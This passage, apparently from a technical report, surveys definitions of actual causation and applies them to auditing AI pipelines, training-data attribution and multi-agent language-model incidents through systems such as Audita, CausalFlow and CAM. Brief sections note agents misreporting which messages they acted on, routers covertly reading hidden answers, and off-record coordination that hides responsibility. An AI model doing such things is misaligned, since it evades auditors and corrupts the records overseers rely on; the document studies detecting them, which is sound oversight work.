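Mueller cites two conditions from Halpern under which, if a middle component depends on the first and the last depends on the middle one, the last is guaranteed to depend on the first. The first component must be able to bring about every value the middle one can take, and every path from the first to the last must pass through the middle one. Mueller expects single neurons and attention heads to rarely meet both conditions, because each has many inputs and many neighbours that provide other paths. Ordinary software probably meets them more often, since one step may pass everything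 to the next in a single message.

Keeping only components that affect the final output can also leave out earlier steps in a causal chain. An earlier study traced how Pythia-70M, a small language model, continues numbered lists. Its circuit included a feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but no components feeding into that feature. Mueller repeated the search with that feature's activation as the outcome and found a chain from features that detect particular numbers, through features for lists of numbers, to features for increasing sequences. An auditor should likewise test each link using the next component's output as the outcome, then test separately whether the first component affects the last.

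### Producing an outcome or only redirecting it

Holding a backup idle solves the timed case but creates a new false positive. Suppose a router can send a faulty invoice to an old model or a new one, either model would flag it, and the router chooses the new one. If the auditor redirects the invoice to the old model but holds that model's alarm at its actual value of 0, neither model flags the invoice and the company pays it. The modified definition therefore counts the router's choice as a cause of the invoice being stopped, although the pipeline would have stopped it whichever model the router chose.

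Philosophers call such a component a switch. Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Productive Actual Causation*, use Hall's distinction between dependence and production to explain the problem. Dependence means that the effect would change if the cause did. Production means that influence passes from the cause to the effect through the steps between them. The modified definition tests only for dependence.

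One response is to rule out abnormal contingencies. This works well for background conditions. A fire needs both oxygen and a struck match, but people single out the match because oxygen is always there. It also handles the malware filter on a day without malware. A strict rule against abnormal contingencies could also exclude the one used for the router, because a working model would not normally stay silent about a faulty invoice. But the same rule would lose the correct verdict on the rule check, because in run 3 a working comparator stays silent too. Lee and Bareinboim add that using normality to deal with switches has problems in stories that combine two scenarios.

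*The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020) writes the NESS test in structural equations. A set of values is sufficient if it guarantees the effect whatever values the other variables take. A value that passes the test is a direct cause, and anything linked to the effect by a chain of direct causes is also a cause. In the timed pipeline, A = 1 guarantees the stop. The chain from the reader breaks at the comparator's alarm, because A = 1 guarantees that F is 0. The reader is therefore not a cause under this test, which requires no contingency search.

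The test's weakness is that it always passes causation along a chain, so it counts the boulder as a cause of the hiker's survival. When the rule check is off and the comparator catches the fault, the test also counts the rule check being off as a cause of the stop. Beckers calls the same verdict unacceptable in the case where Suzy doesn't throw.

An earlier definition by Beckers and Joost Vennekens avoids these results by requiring that the alternative setting would not also have produced the outcome. This rejects the router too, but it also rejects causes it should accept. In Beckers's example, a trainee assassin shoots the victim while a supervisor stands ready to shoot if the trainee doesn't. If the trainee had held fire, the supervisor would have killed the victim, so the definition doesn't count the trainee's shot as a cause. The counterfactual NESS definition therefore requires only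 that the alternative not produce the outcome along the same route or part of it. The trainee's shot now counts as a cause, but so does the router's choice, because the two models are different routes.

**Simplified models.** Under Beckers's 2025 definition, something is a cause if the outcome would depend on it in a suitably simplified model. Simplifying means cutting a connection and treating its effect as unknown. If the auditor cuts the connection between the comparator's alarm and the stop, the pipeline stops the invoice when A is on but might release the payment when A is off, so A is a cause. The reader is not a cause, because it could affect the stop only through the alarm.

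This definition also covers components whose behaviour is partly random. The argument for it is based on how causal claims help people test a model, rather than on intuitions about examples. Lee and Bareinboim prove that the router still qualifies under this definition, because cutting off the unused model has the same effect as cutting off the comparator.

### Productive actual causation

Lee and Bareinboim's own definition combines dependence with production. A component's actual setting is a cause if some alternative setting meets three conditions:

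1. Dependence: the outcome fails when the component takes the alternative setting and the auditor also sets some other variables, if necessary. These variables can take any value, but the change to the component must not affect them by itself. No smaller part of the combined change may end the outcome.
2. Production: on some path from the component to the outcome, every variable in between changes and is itself a cause of the outcome.
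3. Asymmetry: if the component had really had the alternative setting, that setting would not pass the first two conditions for the same outcome.

In the timed pipeline, switching off both A and B releases the payment, but switching off either one alone does not. A acts directly on the stop, so the production condition needs no further check. If A had been off, turning it on could only have stopped the invoice, so "off" fails the dependence condition and A is a cause. The reader meets the dependence condition when A is off, but the comparator's alarm was 0 and stays 0, so the reader fails the production condition.

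Switching the router changes both models' alarms, so the auditor can't hold either alarm fixed, and the invoice stays stopped. If the models have their own off switches, the auditor can switch off the old model, and the router then passes the dependence condition. But the router's opposite choice would pass in the same way, so the router fails on asymmetry.

The definition still needs F, because without it the reader acts directly on the stop and passes all three conditions. The result also depends on the list of components. If the auditor treats the reader and the comparator as fixed background, F becomes ¬A and the auditor has nothing left to set. The rule check then looks exactly like a switch, and the definition rejects it. Lee and Bareinboim accept this, arguing that any definition that rejects switches must also reject a preempting cause with the same equations. Their point about the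 mathematics is fair, but it means the definition can't correct an audit that uses a poor model.

The definition also counts an unneeded antidote as a cause of survival, a problem Lee and Bareinboim leave to a separate judgement about normality. It handles only single causes. On random models with 20 on-off variables and at most three inputs each, their algorithm typically took less than a second. Their checks of the rival definitions exceeded a ten-second limit beyond about 12 variables. The speed advantage shrinks as the number of inputs per variable grows.

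Applied to four of these cases, the definitions give the following answers to the question "Is it a cause?"

| Definition | Rule check that acted first | Router | Boulder | Unneeded antidote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified Halpern-Pearl | Yes | Yes | No | Only jointly |
| NESS with chains | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Beckers and Vennekens | No | No | No | Yes |
| Counterfactual NESS | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
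| Simplified models | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Productive actual causation | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Most people's judgement | Yes | No | No | No |

No definition matches the last row. A practical compromise is to use the modified definition and borrow the idea of asymmetry to test any component that might be a switch. The auditor reruns the case with the component's setting reversed and checks whether the reversed setting would also count as a cause of the same outcome. The router's reversed setting would, so the auditor should report that the router selected the route. The reversed setting of the rule check would not, because turning the check back on can never release the payment.

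### What the log must contain

In 2008, Halpern stated the basic requirement that the model have a variable whose value depends on which potential cause was the actual one. An auditor can check whether a log meets this requirement before any dispute arises by writing down two histories, one in which the rule check stopped the invoice and one in which the comparator did. If both would leave the same entries, the log can't show which part acted, and the auditor should report both possibilities.

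Lee and Bareinboim's example of a file server shows how a detailed record can help identify causes. Alice and then Bob each send a file. If the server keeps the first file, only Alice is a cause of what it stores. If it keeps the last, only Bob is, and if it merges them, both are. A log that records only that a file was saved does not distinguish the three cases, and both clients then count as causes. When the log records whose content survived, the but-for test is enough to identify the causes, and the four definitions that Lee and Bareinboim compare all agree.

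A more detailed outcome also changes the question, however. The router is a but-for cause of "the new model stopped the invoice", even if it is not a cause of the stop. The auditor should therefore keep the disputed outcome as it is and record the details separately:

1. Whether each component ran, with different entries for "did not run" and "ran and raised no alarm".
2. What each component received and returned, so that a rerun can hold the recorded value.
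3. When each component finished, and when the pipeline acted.
4. Which signals the pipeline acted on, allowing for none or several, and the rule for combining them. (*Audita* makes a related check on whether a message's effect arrived.)
5. Why an idle component was idle: an earlier step halted it, a router bypassed it, or somebody had switched it off.
6. For each router, the available routes and the one it chose.

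## Testing training data and processing stages

A log can show that the document reader returned 1,200 for the disputed invoice, but not why it reads that kind of page that way. That depends on the training examples, the cleaning steps that prepared them, and the settings of the training run. An auditor can treat all of these as components, but testing them takes much more computation, because switching off a training example means removing it and training the model again.

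### Duplicated training examples

Suppose the reader can handle one supplier's unusual layout only because its training set includes three nearly identical scans of that layout, any one of which would have been enough. The outcome is that the reader got this quantity right.

| Scans removed before training | Quantity read correctly? |
|---|---|
| None | Yes |
| Any one | Yes |
| Any two | Yes |
| All three | No |

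Leave-one-out retraining applies single ablation to training data by removing one example, retraining the model, and recording the change. Here the change is zero for each scan. But each scan has the other two as a contingency set, so its degree of responsibility is 1/3.

Bai and Zhi (2026) prove this for a simplified learner in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*. The training set falls into groups of interchangeable examples, and the learner needs only one example from a group to learn the whole group. The leave-one-out score is therefore exactly zero for every example that has a duplicate. In a small worked case in *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026), the only point with a non-zero score is the one alone in its cluster.

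Shapley values do better here. In Bai and Zhi's model, each of m copies gets 1/m of the group's value, which matches its degree of responsibility. But the match depends on the copies being interchangeable. In the invoice pipeline, the rule check, reader and comparator each have a degree of responsibility of 1/2, but their Shapley values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

Duplicates don't always score exactly zero. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, work out the case of linear regression with c identical copies of an example:

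effect of removing all c copies ÷ effect of removing one = c(1 − h) / (1 − ch)

Here h is the example's leverage, which measures how strongly its fitted value depends on its own label. With four copies and h = 0.2, removing all four has 16 times the effect of removing one. The ratio grows without limit as h approaches 1/c, so removing all the copies can have a very large effect even when removing one has a small effect.

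Hu and colleagues also describe the opposite case, in which removing two examples changes the prediction less than removing one of them. This matters for Meliou and colleagues' row-deletion definition. *From Causes for Database Queries to Repairs and Model-Based Diagnosis and Back* (2015) notes that the definition carries over to all monotone queries, where deleting more rows can never bring an answer back. Training has no such guarantee, so an auditor also has to check partial removals.

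### Estimating the effect of a group

Influence functions avoid retraining. They estimate how the trained parameters would shift if an example counted for slightly less, and then how that shift would change some quantity f, such as the loss on one test case. For a group S out of N training examples, the standard estimate is a sum:

effect of removing S ≈ (1/N) Σ ∇f · uᵢ, over the examples i in S

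where uᵢ is example i's estimated pull on the parameters. A sum is convenient, because the most influential group of any size is just the top of the list. But it can't represent redundancy. As Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, point out, an exact search for the most influential group is intractable in general, and the additive shortcut over-counts near-duplicates.

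Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a second term:

(1/2N²) u_S · H_f u_S

where u_S is the sum of the group's pulls and H_f is the curvature of f. Multiplied out, this has a part for every pair of examples, normally positive if the two pull the model in similar directions. When an auditor removes several similar, helpful examples, the loss therefore rises by more than the plain sum predicts. When somebody adds them, it falls by less.

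Heo and colleagues tested this by removing groups of similar examples and retraining from scratch on six combinations of dataset and model. The interaction term improved the rank correlation with the true effects by up to 0.67. They also used the scores to choose fine-tuning data for Llama-3.1-8B. Data chosen by plain influence gave an average score of 57.3 on seven tasks, worse than the 63.0 from random selection. Adding the interaction term raised the average to 66.9.

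The correction is partial because it still estimates the parameter shift by simple addition. In Hu and colleagues' regression example, f is linear in the parameters, so it has no curvature and the new term is zero, even though removing four copies has 16 times the effect of removing one.

Tailor and colleagues score a group of examples by how much less certain the model would be about the disputed case without it, so a near-duplicate of an example already chosen adds little. The score can suggest candidates, but it can't show that removing them would change the answer, because it doesn't use the examples' labels directly or indicate which way the prediction would move.

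Sometimes the groups are fixed in advance. *GUDA* (2026) estimates how an image generator would behave without a group of training images, such as all those in one artistic style. It approximates the retrained model by unlearning, which adjusts the existing model to forget the group. This solves the problem of duplicates within a group. But it still removes only one group at a time, so two styles that could each have taught the model the same thing may both score near zero. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) adds that a group's total can hide differences among its members, and that influence estimates are not definitive evidence about individual examples.

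### The smallest set that flips a prediction

For a yes-or-no outcome, the natural question is how few examples one would have to remove to change the answer. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, search for that set in simple text classifiers:

1. Estimate how much removing each training example would change the predicted probability.
2. Sort the examples and add up the changes from the top until the total would cross the threshold.
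3. Update the model approximately, as if those examples were gone, and estimate the influences again.
4. Look for a smaller set inside the first one. Repeat until there is none.

They then retrained without each set to see whether the prediction really flipped. These results are for logistic regression on features from BERT, an early language model:

| Task | Test cases with a set found | Test cases where retraining confirmed the flip | Average size after step 2 | Average size after step 4 |
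|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 79% | 72% | 484 | 303 |
| Essay grades | 9% | 8% | 484 | 135 |
| Emotions | 83% | 71% | 524 | 327 |
| Hate speech | 53% | 44% | 546 | 239 |
| Tweets | 90% | 68% | 858 | 569 |

For tweets, about a quarter of the sets that should have flipped the prediction didn't. The sizes are also only upper limits, as the large reductions between the last two columns suggest. But some sets are tiny. For one favourable film review that the classifier called negative, removing a single training example, a hostile review that also mentioned sex and drugs, would have reversed the prediction. That example is a but-for cause, and the person affected could reasonably argue that it was irrelevant.

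The main early result for neural networks comes from *Datamodels* by Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022). They trained 300,000 image classifiers, each on a random half of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. For each test image, they fitted a linear formula, the datamodel, that uses the list of training images present to predict the classifier's margin, which is its score for the right answer minus its highest score for a wrong one. To find a flipping set, they removed the images with the largest weights in groups of increasing size (10, 20, 40 and so on), retrained for each group, and estimated how many removals would bring the average margin to zero.

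About half of the 300 test images needed 250 or fewer training images removed (0.5% of the training set) to be misclassified, and a fifth needed fewer than 40. Retraining confirmed the misclassification for over 90% of the test images. With the best rival method for ranking training images, getting a fifth of the test images misclassified took more than 600 removals per test image.

Datamodels can detect duplicates that leave-one-out misses, because in a random half of the data the other copies are often absent. With the three scans, both of the others are missing a quarter of the time, so each scan gets a weight of about a quarter of the full effect. With ten copies, the weight falls to 1/512, which would be hard to tell from noise. Smaller samples help: in a random tenth of the data, the nine other copies are all missing 39% of the time. (Ilyas and colleagues did train models on tenths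 as well.)

The choice of "off" state matters as much here as elsewhere. Mislabelling 35 well-chosen training images was enough to flip half of the CIFAR-10 predictions. A wrong label pushes the model towards the wrong answer, whereas removal only takes away support for the right one. Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, found that relabelling under 2% of the training points could always flip a prediction in the simple two-way classifiers they studied. Relabelling is the better test when an auditor suspects bad labels, and removal is better when the complaint is that an example should never have been in the training set.

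### From a flipping set to a contingency set

A smallest flipping set is a joint cause, so removing any one example from it leaves a contingency set for that example, as with the joint causes in the invoice pipeline. If the flipping set has k members, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/k, and no example outside the set has a higher one. The 2005 condition on partial contingencies also holds, because removing fewer than k examples can't flip the prediction.

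An estimated set comes with no such guarantee. Ilyas and colleagues deliberately made theirs 20% larger than the estimate, so that it would reliably flip the prediction, which means that some members are probably unnecessary. For a disputed example x in an estimated set of m examples, the auditor should:

1. Retrain without the whole set and confirm that the prediction flips.
2. Put x back and retrain without the rest. If the original prediction returns, the rest is a contingency set for x. If the prediction stays flipped, this set doesn't need x.
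3. Put other members back, singly or in batches, to make the set smaller.
4. Retrain without a few parts of what remains, to check that no partial removal flips the prediction.

If all four checks succeed, the degree of x is probably at least 1/m. With sets of 250 images, this bound is not very informative, and hardly anyone would say that one photograph in 250 explains a mistake. Treating whole data sources as components may be more useful, because disputes about training data usually concern a supplier or a batch.

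Ilyas and colleagues define the outcome as what classifiers do on average over many retrainings, but the disputed answer came from one particular model. To test that model, the auditor needs the original random seeds and a way to remove an example without disturbing anything else. The experiments in *LoRIF* (2026) do this by keeping the same starting values and the same order of examples, and deleting the example from its own small training batch while leaving the other batches unchanged.

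### What one test costs

When the seeds are lost, or the question is about the training method in general, the auditor has to average over many runs. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) cites evidence that the noise from retraining often hides the effect of removing one example. The effect can still be real. In an experiment in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025), predicted and measured leave-one-out effects were almost uncorrelated until the researchers averaged over a very large number of retrained models. According to *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), the number of runs needed for an error of σ grows as 1/σ², so halving the error takes four times as many runs.

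The *LoRIF* experiments tested 50 examples with 50 seeds each, which took 2,550 training runs, including the runs with nothing removed. The table shows how long this and other tests would take on one machine for three run lengths. The first is 17 seconds, the time Ilyas and colleagues needed to train one classifier.

| Test | Runs | 17 seconds per run | 20 minutes per run | 10 hours per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
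| One proposed contingency set, with and without x, 20 seeds | 40 | 11 minutes | 13 hours | 17 days |
| Leave-one-out for 50 examples, 50 seeds | 2,550 | 12 hours | 35 days | 2.9 years |
| Every pair among 50 examples, 20 seeds | 24,500 | 4.8 days | 340 days | 28 years |
| Datamodels from random halves | 300,000 | 59 days | 11 years | 342 years |

Even when training is fairly slow, it is practical to check one proposed set by retraining, but not to search for one that way. It is therefore best to search with estimates and retrain only for the final check. Datamodels need the most computation at the start, but the same 300,000 models serve every test image, so each new question takes only a little arithmetic and a few confirming runs. Influence functions need only one trained model but are less accurate.

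### Searching the settings of recorded runs

Many failures come from a setting or a processing step. *BugDoc* (Lourenço, Freire and Shasha, 2020) describes a company whose sales forecasts dropped sharply because an outside data feed had switched from monthly to weekly figures. According to *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), practitioners usually trace such faults back through recorded changes to code, configurations and data formats, but those records are separate from the signals that alert them to a fault.

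*BugDoc* automates the search. It looks for a minimal root cause, meaning a combination of settings with which the pipeline always fails and from which nothing can be left out. Its fastest algorithm, Shortcut, starts with a failed run and a successful one that differ in every setting. It copies the successful run's settings into the failed run one at a time, keeping each change if the pipeline still fails and undoing it if the pipeline succeeds. In this example, a run fails if its score is below 0.6:

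| Run | Dataset | Model type | Library version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed run | Iris | Gradient boosting | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Change the dataset | Digits | Gradient boosting | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Change the model type too | Digits | Decision tree | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Change the version too | Digits | Decision tree | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Shortcut attributes the failure to version 2.0 after two new runs, since the last row is the successful run it started from. The number of runs grows linearly with the number of settings, while the number of combinations grows exponentially.

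Lourenço and colleagues say that their root causes are not actual causes. A root cause is enough for failure, but removing it may not bring success, because another root cause may be present. Still, their runs can be used to find a contingency set. The pipeline kept failing after the dataset and model type changed, and succeeded once the version changed too, so the changes to the dataset and model type are a contingency set for the version. This set may not be minimal. One more run, with Iris, gradient boosting and version 1.0, would show whether the version was a but-for cause.

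Shortcut can identify the wrong cause when a replacement setting triggers a different bug. Suppose a pipeline fails whenever version 1 runs on weekly data, and also whenever version 2 runs with its cache on. The failed run has version 1, weekly data and the cache on. The successful one has version 2, monthly data and the cache off. Shortcut first changes the version to 2, and the pipeline still fails, now because of the second bug. It keeps that change and switches to monthly data, and the pipeline fails again. When it then turns the cache off, the pipeline succeeds, so Shortcut reports the cache setting as the cause, although it played no part in the original failure. The original and updated Halpern-Pearl definitions can produce the same error when settings have several values.

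A second version, Stacked Shortcut, repeats the search against several successful runs and combines the answers. It is less likely to leave out part of a root cause, but it can include settings that aren't part of it. A third algorithm fits a decision tree to all the recorded runs, picks a branch that contains only failures, and varies every other setting to see whether the failures continue. If a run succeeds, the algorithm rebuilds the tree. It can find causes such as "a value above 5", but may need exponentially many runs.

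On artificial pipelines with 3 to 15 settings, *BugDoc* had a better balance of precision and recall than two earlier explanation tools given the same number of runs. It also found all the known causes of failure in three real pipelines. One of these trained an image generator with six settings of up to five values each, and each run took about 10 hours. Trying all 15,625 combinations would take nearly 18 years, while a single Shortcut search takes at most six runs, or 60 hours. The guarantees assume that the same settings always give the same result, but training often gives different results from the same settings.

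A more recent system, *Plumbline* (2026), applies an AI agent to failed training runs of language models. The agent forms a hypothesis from the records, then tries to reject it with whichever available test needs the least computing, such as running one operation on an ordinary processor. Finally, it reruns the failed job with one change. This order saves a lot of computing. The last step is a but-for test, so it may wrongly rule out both of two faults when either could have made the run fail on its own.

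### Repairing one module at a time

Overlapping faults like these are common in pipelines built from separately trained modules. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) studies a system that captions photographs. A visual detector lists words for what it detects, a language model turns them into possible captions, and a reranker picks the best. The researchers paid online workers to correct a module's output instead of switching the module off. They then fed the corrected version back into the pipeline and had other workers judge the final captions for 1,000 images.

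| Modules repaired | Satisfactory captions | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | |
| Visual detector | 68.0% | 10.2 |
| Language model | 59.3% | 1.5 |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 15.8 |
| All three | 86.9% | 29.1 |

Repairing the reranker helped more than repairing the detector, which the system's designers had expected to matter most. The separate gains add up to 27.5 points, close to the joint gain of 29.1, so on average there is little sign of interaction.

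Correcting only the detector's list of activities slightly lowered the share of satisfactory captions, to 57.1%, because the language model often couldn't make a plausible sentence from the corrected words. In one case, the detector had wrongly listed a computer in a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. Correcting the list made the caption worse, because the language model assigned a low probability to a bear in glasses and produced a caption about a person instead. For 19.2% of the images, most workers found no suitable caption among the reranker's ten best candidates.

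For a single bad caption, the auditor can treat each module's fault as a component and "the caption was unsatisfactory" as the outcome. If repairing the detector or the reranker alone leaves the caption bad, but repairing both makes it good, the failure is overdetermined and each fault has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. Finding such cases requires repairing modules in pairs. Nushi and colleagues' comparison covers repairs to each module alone and to all three together, but not to the three possible pairs. The full set of repairs cost $1,850, about half of it for correcting the language model, so testing the missing pairs would have been far cheaper than rebuilding the wrong module.

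## Auditing a chain of language-model agents after a failure

Many pipelines now use several language-model agents that plan, delegate and check one another's work by exchanging messages. An auditor can test each message by removing or rewriting it. This is harder than repairing the modules of a captioning system, because an agent that doesn't receive an expected message may improvise, and may do so differently on every run. The message log may also belong to a company that stands to lose from the audit.

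An auditor can investigate an incident in five steps: declare the outcome, recover the record, list the messages that could have affected the outcome, replay the run with changes, and report the causes with their contingency sets. Du and Chen's *Audita* system covers all five.

### Declare the outcome

A program must be able to check the outcome against the record. In the robot facility that Du and Chen simulate, the safety outcome becomes true as soon as a robot is less than 0.5 metres from a person. For a team of agents that writes software, the outcome might be that the final code fails its tests. Harm that builds up without crossing a threshold doesn't fit this format, and *Audita* excludes it.

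Attribution also depends on whether the outcome is a failure or a success. The faulty invoice's rejection was overdetermined because the rule check and the comparator were each enough to stop it. If both had been off and the company had paid the invoice, each lapse would have been a but-for cause of the payment, since switching on either check would have prevented it.

Robot accidents seem rarely to have two or more causes that were each sufficient, which would make them overdetermined. Du and Chen collected 42 public accident records and found no overdetermined accidents. Whenever several things had gone wrong, the accident had needed all of them. The records could understate overdetermination, because investigators who have found one sufficient cause may not look for a second. Failures can still be overdetermined, as when a bad caption improves only after repairs to two modules.

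### Recover the record

In *Audita*, every message carries its author's name, its content, a list of the earlier messages it acts on, the effect its author intends, and a digital signature. A recorder seals each batch of messages with a short code computed from all of them. The vendor, operator, insurer and regulator all hold the same code, so none of them can alter a message later without the others noticing. This takes 393 bytes per message and about 118 kilobytes per incident.

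Du and Chen attacked this signed record and an unsigned copy. Forged messages in the unsigned copy made the audit blame an innocent party in all 450 trials, while forgeries in the signed record never changed the verdict. Signatures can't prevent someone from deleting messages, but the seal reveals the deletion. If two commands were each enough to cause an accident and someone deletes the second, the auditor can no longer tell whether another command would have caused the accident without the first. The auditor therefore reports the first command's degree of responsibility as between 1/2 and 1. In all 450 deletion tests, the reported range included the true value.

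A signature proves who wrote a message, but not that the message is accurate. An agent can list a message it ignored as one it acted on, or leave out one it used. Replay is a partial check, because removing a message that an agent relied on should usually change what the agent does.

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events so that people can trace and audit their operation. Du and Chen say that the Act requires these records, but that signatures, links between messages and causal analysis are their own proposals. An operator could therefore probably comply with a plain event log that can't distinguish a command that caused an accident from one that never took effect. A draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, maps an audit log for agents to the Act's logging article. The log chains its entries together so that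 edits can be detected, but signatures are optional and entries don't record which earlier messages an agent acted on. An auditor relying on the Act should check whether it classes the system as high-risk and when the logging duty applies.

### List the messages that could have mattered

The auditor follows the links backwards from the outcome and keeps every message with a path to it. *Audita* then drops any message whose intended effect never happened.

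Du and Chen show why this check matters with two incidents that have identical transcripts. In both, two agents each order a change of speed that would be enough to cause an accident. Both orders take effect in the first incident, but a lock blocks the second order in the second incident. Anyone who reads only the transcript must give the same verdict on both, and so will be wrong about one. An auditor who also has the recorded state of the machines can distinguish them. In the first incident, each order has a degree of 1/2. In the second, the order that took effect has a degree of 1 and the blocked order has a degree of 0.

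The list of components must also include required messages that nobody sent. *Audita* keeps a register of duties and counts any required message that is missing as a component. In each of 74 simulated incidents, a machine struck a maintenance worker because a supervisor had not sent a required halt, although every command sent followed the rules. *Audita* attributed all 74 incidents to the missing halt, while testing one existing message at a time attributed them all to the agent that had moved the machine.

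Whole messages can be too coarse. Lyu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *CAM*, studied MetaGPT, a system in which agents with roles such as product manager pass documents to one another before writing code. In a sample of 100 failures, they traced 83 to flaws in these documents, and correcting the flaws fixed 78 of them. Removing a whole agent would not show which part of its document mattered, so they divided the documents into 12 features:

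| Category | Number of features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 3 | Task statement, programming language |
| Analysis | 4 | Requirement analysis, comparison with similar problems |
| Design | 2 | Data structures, implementation approach |
| Dependency | 3 | Required packages, list of files |

Agents often revise earlier documents, which would create loops in a causal model. Lyu and colleagues avoid this by using only the final version of each feature, but their model then can't represent the effect of a draft that an agent later rewrote.

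### Replay with changes

Suppose two planning agents each propose an unsafe speed, and either proposal would be enough to cause a failure. A dispatcher combines them into one command, the robot's controller carries it out, and the robot comes too close to a worker. Du and Chen use this structure to show that testing agents one at a time can miss both planners, because changing either proposal alone would not prevent the failure.

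| Message removed | Robot too close? | Score when changing one message at a time | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | | |
| Planner 1's proposal | Yes | 0 | 1/2 |
| Planner 2's proposal | Yes | 0 | 1/2 |
| Both proposals | No | Not tested | |
| Dispatcher's command | No | 1 | 1 |
| Controller's command | No | 1 | 1 |

Scoring the agents one at a time assigns no blame to either planner and all of it to the dispatcher and controller, which passed the mistake on. Removing both planners' proposals together shows that they jointly caused the failure, and each proposal is a contingency set for the other. *Audita* also reports that the dispatcher and controller only relayed what they received, which a degree of 1 doesn't show.

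*Audita* searches every combination of candidates, which took 0.92 seconds with 8 candidates and 62.1 seconds with 14. It then reruns the incident for each cause it finds and drops any the rerun doesn't confirm.

The auditor must also decide how the other agents may respond when a command is removed. In the simulated facility, removing a command also removes the commands that depended on it, but all others stay as recorded, and no agent can issue a replacement. This holds the rest of the team at its actual behaviour, as a witness does, and is suited to finding what caused this accident. To find out whether the accident would have happened anyway, the auditor has to let the other agents respond.

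*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) changes only one step per replay. For each step of a failed run, a language model proposes three small corrections. The system tests each correction by keeping the earlier steps and recomputing the later ones. The step scores 1 if any correction turns the failure into a success, and 0 otherwise. On arithmetic, programming and two kinds of web research, these corrections repaired 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%).

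Suppose an agent misreads a price in step 2 and a delivery date in step 5, and either mistake is enough to make the final answer wrong. Correcting only the date leaves the price wrong, so step 5 scores 0. Correcting only the price leaves the date wrong, so step 2 also scores 0, unless the agent happens to read the date correctly when it redoes step 5. In that case, step 2 gets all the blame. *CausalFlow* never corrects two steps together, so when both score 0, it can't distinguish this failure from one that no correction would fix. A step can also score 0 because the proposed corrections were poor or the agent lacked information it needed.

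A score of 1 is not conclusive either. The score is the best of three attempts, with no check on how often the run would succeed if the agent simply tried again from the same point. For the web-research tasks, nobody reran the corrected run, and a language model predicted whether it would have succeeded. Bonagiri and colleagues audited 30 repairs from each of these tasks and put the precision at 90.9% and 86.2%. The model that wrote the corrections could also see the right answer. Hiding the answer lowered *CausalFlow*'s repair rate on the hardest question set by 21 percentage points, from 21.9% to nearly zero.

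### Change two things at once

*CascadeLedger* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows what changing several parts together adds to an audit of a system that tries a small model first. A router then decides whether to call a checker or a larger model. The router must not use the result of a call it hasn't made, such as a stored answer from the larger model, but a faulty router might read that answer without leaving a trace in the log.

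To check whether a router used information that should be hidden from it, the auditor reruns a decision with the same visible information and random numbers, changing only something hidden. If the router's choice changes, it must have used the hidden information. Hu and colleagues planted several kinds of fault, including routers whose choice changes only when two hidden items change together. Changing one item at a time detected 99.84% of the faults in which the router read a hidden item directly, but none of the faults that needed two changes. Also changing items together detected 99.29% of the two-change faults, with no false alarms on routers without faults.

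The zero result was certain in advance because the faults were designed to need two changes. The experiment can't show how common such faults are, but it does show that checking for them can take few tests, since the four kinds of hidden information listed in *CascadeLedger* make only six pairs. The method assumes that the recorder does not falsify the record.

Lyu and colleagues search for joint causes of success instead of failure. They take coding problems that the team solved and look for minimal groups of features in the team's documents that make the code fail when all of them contain errors. A language model writes the errors, which must be plausible. The researchers inspected 100 errors and found that 99 were realistic and fitted their context.

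The 12 features form 1,585 groups of up to five members, and one run of the team can use 10,000 tokens (pieces of text a model reads or writes). *CAM* therefore allows at most 100 runs per problem and uses influence sets to choose among the groups:

1. Put errors into a group of features and run the team.
2. Compare every other feature with its original version. Those whose meaning has changed form the group's influence set. Agents often correct one another's mistakes, so an error may not spread to everything that comes after it.
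3. Try groups with large expected influence first, estimating the influence of an untested group from the smaller groups inside it.
4. If the code still works, skip groups of the same size that lie entirely within the influence set, on the reasoning that the run has already disturbed those features.

The last step saves runs but isn't safe, because a feature may change harmlessly in response to an error elsewhere even though a direct error in it could break the code. The groups that *CAM* skips are therefore undecided, like those that a beam search discards.

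The features differed greatly in how often they mattered alone. Of the groups *CAM* found that contained the task statement, 97.1% contained nothing else. The figure was 53.9% for data structures and only 21.2% for the programming language. In the other 78.8%, an error in the programming language broke the code only together with errors in other features. Lyu and colleagues take this as a sign of subtle incompatibilities and recommend checking features against one another. Redundancy seems at least as good an explanation: the agents can work out the right language from the other features as long as those are intact.

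Two programmers also ranked the features by hand on 15% of the problems. Across 12 combinations of dataset and model, their rankings had a rank correlation of 0.76 to 0.91 with *CAM*'s. This is evidence that *CAM* identifies which features matter on average, but it is weaker evidence about any particular failure.

The rankings also helped with repairs. Lyu and colleagues improved the three highest-ranked features in each of 216 failures, and the code then passed in 73.6% of cases. Improving three random features worked in 27.8% of cases, and improving the three longest worked in 39.4%. Because they improved three features at once, a successful repair doesn't show which one was at fault.

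### Replay a system that does not repeat exactly

*Audita*'s guarantees depend on three assumptions, and Du and Chen explain what happens without them.

| Assumption | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|
| The auditor can rerun the system exactly | Replay gives probabilities instead of certain answers |
| Agents influence one another only through recorded messages | The audit misses some causes. When 31% of coordination took place off the record, 0.157 of the responsibility became invisible, but nobody received too much blame in 1,200 trials |
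| Nobody has stolen a signing key | The record attributes the thief's messages to the key's owner |

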